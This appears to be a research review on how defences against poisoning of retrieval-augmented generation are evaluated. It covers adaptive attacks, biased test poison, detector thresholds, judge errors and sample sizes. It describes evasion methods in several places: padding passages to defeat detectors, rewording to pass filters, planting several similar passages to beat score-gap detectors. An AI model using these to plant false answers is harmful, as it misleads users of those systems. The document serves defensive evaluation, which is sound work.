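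Independent testing is much rarer than adaptive testing. The annotators had some concern about independence in 109 papers and little concern in one, because researchers nearly always test their own defences against attacks they have rebuilt themselves. Of the papers, 108 (92%) reported that the defence improved protection, nine reported mixed results and one reported that protection got worse. Lenient tests probably explain part of this high success rate, but researchers also tend not to publish defences that fail.

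### What a broken defence proves, and a surviving one

The case for distrusting a defence that has only passed its designers' tests has three premises:

1. A defence is robust only if it holds against every attack that a real attacker could feasibly carry out, because the attacker chooses which one to use.
2. A test tries only a few of these attacks.
3. The people who choose them have usually designed the defence, and they have little to gain from a long search for its weaknesses.

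If all three are true, one successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a defence holds against all feasible attacks. Failed attacks are only weak evidence for that claim, and no number of them can prove it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an experiment can at most fail to show that a defence is broken, and that a good evaluation tries as hard as possible to break it.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence is sound if the test was likely to find any flaw. In an invented example, 50 of 100 new defences are sound and 50 have a flaw that a skilled attacker could exploit. A quick test that finds 10% of the flaws breaks five defences. Of the 95 that survive, 50 are sound, so passing the test raises the chance that a defence is sound only from 50% to 53%. A thorough test that finds 90% of the flaws breaks 45 defences and leaves 55, of which 50 are sound, so passing it raises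 the chance to 91%.

The third premise is a tendency with exceptions. Mohanty and colleagues published the failure of their own defence. Munir and colleagues compared TRIS with TrustRAG under adaptive attacks, this time with TrustRAG's optional memory check on. TrustRAG did slightly better: two kinds of attack succeeded 20% and 30% of the time against it, and 27% and 33% of the time against TRIS. The test used only 30 questions, so these differences could easily be chance, and Munir and colleagues withdrew any claim that TRIS resists adaptive attackers better.

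A defence's designers could be its best attackers, since they know it better than anyone. Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to release it in a form that lets others try.

### Limits on real attackers

A defence that fails an adaptive test can still be worth running, because most people who plant false text will not have studied the defence, and few will spend days searching for text that gets past it. An attacker outside the company may not know which filter it uses, and often cannot see whether the filter caught a failed passage or the retriever ranked it too low. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

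This objection limits what can be concluded from a broken defence, but it does not make a defence that survives testing more trustworthy. An operator who relies on attackers being ignorant or lazy is predicting how people will behave, which experiments on passages cannot check. That prediction is also least safe for the most valuable targets, because someone who stands to gain a lot from one false answer can spend weeks preparing a single passage and, if the defence is public, practise on a copy of it.

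Evasion can also have a price. A passage that avoids a filter may rank lower or persuade the generator less often. Suppose the library installs a filter that looks for copied questions, and an attacker compares three versions of a passage about the iron bridge:

| Version | Passes the filter | Succeeds if it passes | Succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| Question reworded | 90% | 90% | 81% |
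| Question left out | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The attacker chooses the reworded version, so the filter has lowered the attacker's best success rate from 95% to 81%, a real but small gain. Someone who tested only the copied version would have concluded that the filter lowered it to 2%.

Evading a filter weakens some attacks more than others. In TriShieldRAG, leaving out the copied question weakened the attack far more on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. In TRIS, rewording the question barely affected retrieval. This loss is worth measuring, because a filter that forces attackers to use much weaker passages helps even if they can always get past it.

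A related argument is that several filters together may set conditions no passage can meet. Munir and colleagues argue that having to pass all of TRIS's checks at once makes the attacker's search much harder, even without a formal guarantee.

Adding filters can make an attack harder without making it hard enough to prevent. If three independent filters each let through 10% of an attacker's drafts, one draft in 1,000 gets past all three. An attacker who writes 3,000 drafts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and a language model can produce that many short texts cheaply. Extra filters give lasting protection only if almost no text can get past all of them and still promote the false answer.

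There is no good evidence yet of such a conflict. Some passages written like Wikipedia articles got past TRIS even though nobody had searched for its weak points. When Thornton's attacker optimised for word matching and embeddings together, both documents still reached the top five under hybrid retrieval. But nobody has run the level 2 and 3 attacks on TRIS, so its conditions may conflict more than these results suggest.

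This argument does not apply to certificates, because a proof covers every attack within its budget, not just those tested. TRIS has no certificate, and Munir and colleagues suggest using it to filter passages before RobustRAG combines the answers. This would need care because a clustering filter compares passages with each other, so planted passages could cause it to discard honest ones. One planted passage might then remove several honest votes, which RobustRAG's proof does not allow for. A filter that judges each passage separately, such as the overlap check, would not have this problem.

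### What a credible test reports

A paper should list which parts of the defence the attacker knows, including thresholds and models, and explain how the attack uses that knowledge. The RAGDefender paper only partly meets this requirement, because it does not explain how its attack made the planted passages less similar.

The **search budget** includes the number of drafts, the number of queries and the computing time. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens, while rewording a passage once takes a single query. Plotting success against effort shows whether the success rate was still rising when the search stopped. If it was, an attacker with a larger budget would do better.

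A low attack success rate is ambiguous unless the test also checks whether the poisoned passages got past the defence. The filter may have caught them, the retriever may have missed them, or the generator may not have repeated their claims. Before measuring the success of their adaptive attack, Mohanty and colleagues ran every poisoned document through TriShieldRAG's actual scoring code. Their software would have stopped the experiment if any document had reached the blocking threshold, but none did. If a defence catches some of the passages, the equivalent is to report the share that got through.

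Mohanty and colleagues also recorded what each stage did with every question. They could tell from these records, though not from the overall success rates, that the defence depended on a single rule.

An attack that fails without the defence cannot show that the defence works. Liu and colleagues give an example from a study of whether attackers can reconstruct clinical notes from stored embeddings. Even without protection, the overlap between the reconstructed and original text was only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the reconstruction tool could not handle medical language. A low score with protection would therefore have reflected a poor attack.

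A test must also compare the adaptive attack's success rates with the defence on and off. TriShieldRAG gave no protection against the adaptive attack on Natural Questions, but it would seem to help if the baseline were the original attack's success rate.

Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate. Suppose one detector catches 90% of evasive passages and flags 20% of clean ones, while another catches 75% and flags 2%. If an operator raises the first detector's threshold until it also flags only 2% of clean passages, it may catch just half of the evasive ones. Liu and colleagues call for matched false-positive rates when comparing detectors that reveal whether a system has used someone's documents, and the same reasoning applies to detectors of poison. Researchers should set the threshold on clean passages before the attack begins, because an operator has to choose it without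 having seen the attacker's passages.

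## What attack success rates and detection scores leave out

A defence can face a well-designed attack and still get a misleading score. The poisoned passages in the test may share a telltale feature that an attacker could easily leave out. A detector may score nearly all the poisoned passages as more suspicious than clean ones but use a threshold that lets them through. A count of successful attacks may include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. Two preprints from October 2026 measured these errors, one for detectors and one for attack success rates.

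### Giveaways in the test passages

Kumar and Sahaym checked how 21 published evaluations of defences built their poison. They verified that eight used passages containing the target question word for word. Five more used poison with another giveaway. Some of these five repeated a piece of text up to ten times, and in one, the poisoned passages had 119 to 162 words while the clean ones all had 100. Word count alone separated that poison from clean text with an AUROC of 0.999. Of the other eight, two used poison without the question and six gave too little detail to tell.

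Evaluations that used attack passages containing a copy of the question include those of TRIS, TriShieldRAG, RAGDefender and TrustRAG. The TrustRAG paper reports that its main tests left the question out, but Kumar and Sahaym found no way to leave it out in the released attack code, so TrustRAG's low attack success rates may come from passages that did contain the question.

Two numbers describe these giveaways before anyone runs a defence:

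containment = share of poisoned passages that contain their target question word for word

length overlap = share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean passages

Suppose these percentiles are 80 and 200 words in the library's corpus. If four planted passages have 40 words each and the fifth has 90, the length overlap is 0.2.

In a corpus of medical abstracts, every passage of poison generated from PoisonedRAG's template contained its target question in full (a containment of 1), and the passages' lengths did not overlap with those of the genuine abstracts (a length overlap of 0). A rule that only counted words caught all the poison, as did a rule that only looked for the question. A more elaborate detector could therefore score perfectly on this poison without using any other signal.

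Kumar and Sahaym isolated the effect of the copied question using the passages that PoisonedRAG's creators released for Natural Questions. They ran each defence on these passages with the question in front, as the attack's code inserts them, and again with only the question deleted. For RAGuard, they used their own version of the filter for extreme perplexity and similarity.

| Measure | Question in front | Question deleted |
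|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages retrieved | 99% | 93% |
| RAGuard, AUROC | 0.953 | 0.758 |
| RAGuard, miss rate | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| RAGuard, false-positive rate | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| RAGuard, miss rate at 5% false positives | 21.6% | 79.6% |
| TrustRAG's clustering step, miss rate | 0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender, miss rate | 4.5% | 17.2% |

RAGuard's false-positive rate barely changed, so a more lenient threshold does not explain the extra misses. Its AUROC also fell, which means it became worse at distinguishing poisoned text from clean text across thresholds overall.

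TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because they compare passages with each other, and five passages written for one question resemble each other even without that giveaway. An attacker can remove this resemblance too by planting only one passage.

The 93% retrieval rate would probably be lower in a larger corpus. This one had 24,295 documents, and the retriever returned ten per question. In the full corpus of 2.7 million passages, where the retriever returned five per question, PoisonedRAG's payloads without the question made up only 48% of the results.

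Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages that Contriever ranked highest for each question. When the poisoned passages began with the question, all five were poisoned for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the poisoned passages, but for 84 questions it left the generator with no passages.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, and 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use. Both omissions matter. On a corpus of financial texts, TrustRAG's clustering step missed only 0.9% of the poison but also removed 66.5% of the clean passages. AUROC alone can mislead because it depends only on the order of the scores.

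Suppose a detector flags every passage that scores 0.5 or more, and an attacker edits four poisoned passages in a way that lowers their scores:

| Passages | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 |
| Poisoned, before the edit | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 |
| Poisoned, after the edit | 0.08, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 |

Before the edit, the AUROC is 1 and the detector catches every poisoned passage. After it, the poisoned passage still scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of one poisoned and one clean passage, so the AUROC is 0.94. But all four poisoned scores are below 0.5, so the miss rate is 100%. An operator who knew that the scores had dropped could lower the threshold to 0.15, which would catch three of the four without flagging any clean passage.

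Kumar and Sahaym produced this failure with their own detector, a small neural network whose inputs include a passage's length and whether it contains the question. They padded the poisoned medical passages with words from clean abstracts, in random order, until their length was normal for the corpus. The retriever still returned 96% of the padded passages.

| Measure | Original poison | Padded poison |
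|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Miss rate at the detector's own threshold | 0% | 98.6% |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Miss rate at 5% false positives | 0% | 32.1% |

(RAGuard's AUROC in the earlier table is also 0.953, but this is a coincidence.)

The network had learned to associate short passages with poison, so it classified long ones as safe. Retraining it without the length feature cut the miss rate on padded poison from 98.8% to 2.6%. A gradient-boosted tree missed none of the padded poison, even with the length feature. The failure therefore came from how one detector scored passages, and other detectors won't necessarily share it. But TrustRAG's clustering step also failed on the same passages, and its miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%.

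Moving the threshold recovers part of the loss. The 32.1% in the table is what the ranking would allow at 5% false positives, but an operator has to choose a threshold without seeing the poison, for example from the scores of clean passages. When Kumar and Sahaym set the threshold this way for poison padded with ordinary sentences, the miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, and the false-positive rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

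A new threshold helps little when the detector can no longer rank poisoned passages above clean ones. When the poisoned passages neither contained the question nor had an unusual length, the detector's AUROC on the medical corpus was about 0.5, and the same threshold adjustment lowered the miss rate by only 2.9 points. However, the retriever returned only 18% of those passages.

Padding with ordinary sentences made a perplexity filter miss 36% of the poison and RAGuard miss 52%. When the padding was shuffled words, both caught everything, because jumbled text has high perplexity. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that the ordinary sentences worked by diluting the suspicious text, not by adding length, so they withdrew an earlier claim about these two filters. An attacker could use ordinary sentences as padding under either explanation.

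### Limits of the detector study

Kumar and Sahaym claim only that containment and length overlap predict which corpora will give near-perfect detection scores, and they tested just four corpora. For individual combinations of corpus, attack and defence, the two measures predicted the wrong direction of change in 40 of 90 cases, which is little better than guessing.

In 15 of the 16 pairs of corpus and attack, the researchers generated the poison from published templates instead of using the original passages. Their main tests used only 40 questions per corpus, a single retriever (MiniLM) and no reranker. They also rebuilt most of the defences themselves, which can introduce errors. In an earlier draft, their version of a detector called DRS flagged 98.5% of clean passages from Natural Questions, but this fell to 15.4% after they corrected a calibration mistake.

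The survey of evaluations and the deletion test on PoisonedRAG's passages are the most reliable results, because neither depends on the researchers' detector or on poison they wrote. The researchers do not recommend the detector as a defence. An attacker who could query it got 97.7% of the retrieved passages past it.

### Failures that a defence introduces

A defence can stop some attacks and cause others to succeed. To count both, Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, saved four answers to each question. The question, the target answer and the generator stayed the same, while the researchers varied whether the retrieved passages included poison and whether the defence was on. In this table, each r is the share of answers that give the target answer:

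| Retrieved passages | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | r_c0 | r_c1 |
| Poisoned | r_p0 | r_p1 |

Two quantities describe what happens to the poisoned answers when the defence is switched on. P is the share of questions on which the target answer disappears (prevented failures), and J is the share on which it appears for the first time (introduced failures). Three more follow:

N = P − J = r_p0 − r_p1, the net reduction under poisoning

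H = r_c1 − r_c0, the increase on clean passages

Γ = (r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1) = N + H

Γ is the amount by which the defence shrinks the gap between poisoned and clean retrieval. A defence can therefore have a positive Γ just by making clean answers worse.

This happened with TrustRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question and Llama-3-8B as the generator. Under string matching, which looks for the target answer anywhere in the output, TrustRAG prevented 20 failures and introduced 20 others, so the total under poisoning stayed at 60 and N was 0. On clean passages, failures rose from 17 to 29, so H was 12 points. Γ was therefore also 12, although TrustRAG had not reduced the number of failures under poisoning.

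Seventeen answers contained the target string even without any poison, so an ordinary attack success rate can overstate the poison's effect. It counts all 60 undefended answers that contained the string after poisoning, although only 46 of them gained it because of the poisoned retrieval.

Some tests cannot detect failures that a defence introduces. *InceptionRAG*, for example, saves computing time by applying each defence only to questions on which the attack has already succeeded. Scored that way, TrustRAG would appear to have stopped 20 of 60 attacks, and the score would omit the 20 failures it introduced.

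### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

Many of the failures that TrustRAG appeared to introduce were not real. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string-matching result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented failures but only 6 of the 20 introduced ones. In the other 14, the answer named the target while questioning or rejecting the poisoned evidence. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations (the median on a separate set of questions was about 170 words), so it has more chances to mention an answer it rejects.

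GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer endorsed the target. The table shows the counts per 100 questions with one planted passage. The keyword method is adapted from RobustRAG, and the last row shows the results of adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence.

| Defence | HotpotQA, string | HotpotQA, judge | Natural Questions, string | Natural Questions, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
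| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Keyword method | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Cautionary instruction | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG shows no benefit when scored by string matching, but it lowers the judge's count by more than two-thirds. On Natural Questions, the keyword method looks slightly better than TrustRAG under string matching and clearly worse under the judge. The cautionary instruction made results worse under both scoring rules.

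The table leaves out cases where the judge answered "uncertain". On HotpotQA there were 9 of these without a defence and 10 with TrustRAG. Even if all 10 were endorsements and none of the 9 were, there would still be fewer endorsements with TrustRAG (21) than without a defence (35).

The remaining answers can be wrong even when the count of endorsements falls. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure accuracy on 200 clean questions per dataset, but the judge was uncertain about 147 of TrustRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 139 on Natural Questions. They therefore do not establish whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of ordinary answers. They also adapted the defences to a common interface, so the rankings may not hold for the original systems.

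Even saving the output incorrectly can change a result. An early version of their software kept only the first line of the keyword method's answers. When they restored the full text, the method's string-matching count on HotpotQA rose from 23 to 60 with one planted passage and from 26 to 91 with five.

Scoring rules vary between papers. Edemacu and colleagues use string matching for both attack success and accuracy, so an answer that mentions both 1887 and 1921 counts as both a successful attack and a correct answer. String matching can also miss a successful attack when the answer paraphrases the target, so *InceptionRAG* adds a list of paraphrases.

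*PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) labels each response by whether it supports the true answer, the attacker's target answer, both or neither. The attack presents the false answer as a recent event that does not contradict known facts. In one test on Natural Questions, several copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 debated the retrieved documents. The attack succeeded on 39% of questions when only responses supporting the target alone were counted, and on 64% when responses supporting both answers were also counted.

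### Errors made by the judge

The judge also needs checking. Dahal and Xiong compared their judge's verdicts with those of people who did not know which system had produced each answer. They deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample of 100 answers. Of the 95 answers that had a target to endorse, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the people on 64 of the other 69.

Other papers report closer agreement. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which presents a defence, the judge matched the human majority on 98 of 100 answers. In both disagreements it counted a hedged mention as an endorsement, which would slightly overstate attack success. *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents an attack, reports agreement on 285 of 300 answers across the three usual test sets.

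High agreement on successful attacks can hide an error that grows when a defence works. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

On HotpotQA, people counted 75 successes in the *ToxicRAG* sample. The judge labelled 73 of them as successes, so s is 0.97, and did the same for 5 of the 25 failures, so f is 0.2. These errors partly cancel, so the judge reported a success rate of 78% when the true rate was 75%. If a defence lowered the true rate to 5% and the judge kept making errors at the same rates, it would report 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 24%, making the defence look far worse than it is.

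A researcher who knows s and f can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

However, 25 failures give only a rough estimate of f, and the judge may make more mistakes on long, hedged answers than on short ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores is especially dangerous.

### A detector that fails when poison fills the context

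Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that measure how unevenly retrieval scores are spread. Suppose such a detector uses the gap between the two highest scores. If one planted passage scores 0.95 and the best clean passage scores 0.65, the gap is 0.30. But if an attacker plants five passages that all score between 0.93 and 0.95, the gap is at most 0.02 and the set looks ordinary.

With one planted passage per question, the score-gap detector caught 59 of the 60 HotpotQA answers that contained the target string. With five planted passages, it caught none of the 96 answers that did. Both tests used the same threshold, set on clean questions for a false-positive rate of 1%. On Natural Questions, the detector's catches fell from 32 of 64 to 1 of 92. The pattern was the same with a second generator, Mistral-7B.

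Unlike the failure in the padding experiment, this one also shows in the AUROC, which dropped from 0.999 to 0.46. Moving the threshold could not fix it. Even at a nominal false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 4 of the 96.

TrustRAG's clustering step has the opposite weakness, since it detects groups of similar passages but not a lone one. A test would therefore favour the score-gap detector if it always planted one passage and TrustRAG if it always planted five.

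### What 100 questions can show

Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 11 used 100 target questions per dataset. Many reported differences are too small to distinguish from chance with a sample of that size.

The usual 95% error bar for a rate p measured on n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The usual formula for error bars relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred questions, these error bars are usually much too small. For example, if an attack succeeds on 0 of 100 questions, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. The Wilson interval, which Dahal and Xiong use for single rates, runs from 0% to 3.7% in this case. For 3 successes in 100 it runs from about 1%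 to 8.5%, and for 60 in 100 from 50% to 69%.

When two defences face the same questions, only the questions on which their results differ can show which is better. If neither is better, each such question is like a coin toss. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 46 questions with TrustRAG and 42 with the keyword method, as judged by string matching. The evidence for the keyword method is strongest if the two defences differed on exactly four questions, all in its favour, but four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. If they differed on more questions, with some favouring TrustRAG, the evidence would be weaker. A difference of at least six questions is needed to pass the usual 5% test, so the one-point gain from adding clustering to TRIS's overlap filter is far too small.

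Larger differences can pass this test. On the 77 questions from Natural Questions where the judge reached a decision for both defences, the endorsement rate was 14.3 percentage points lower with TrustRAG than with the keyword method (95% interval 3.9 to 24.3 points).

Comparing rates from two papers is harder because a reader usually cannot match the results question by question. With 100 questions in each paper and rates near 50%, two identical systems can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance alone.

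All these calculations treat the questions as independent. In the experiments by Dahal and Xiong, ten questions at a time shared one set of planted passages, so their results may rise and fall together. If questions come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the sample is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With n = 100, m = 10 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 53. Dahal and Xiong allow for this by resampling whole groups when they compute intervals for the effect of a defence. For TrustRAG on HotpotQA with one planted passage, the net reduction by string matching was 0 points, with an interval from −12 to 13.

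Repeating an experiment on the same questions does not enlarge the sample either. Kumar and Sahaym ran their tests five times with different random settings, but the retrieved passages were nearly identical each time, so they do not treat the small spread between runs as a sign of precision.

Papers that reuse a test set can also share its bias. Wang and colleagues tested PURPOSE on the 100 questions per dataset that came with PoisonedRAG, and the tests of RAGuard and TriShieldRAG used the same questions. If those questions are easier to attack than most, all of these papers will overstate the danger, and comparing their results will not reveal the error.
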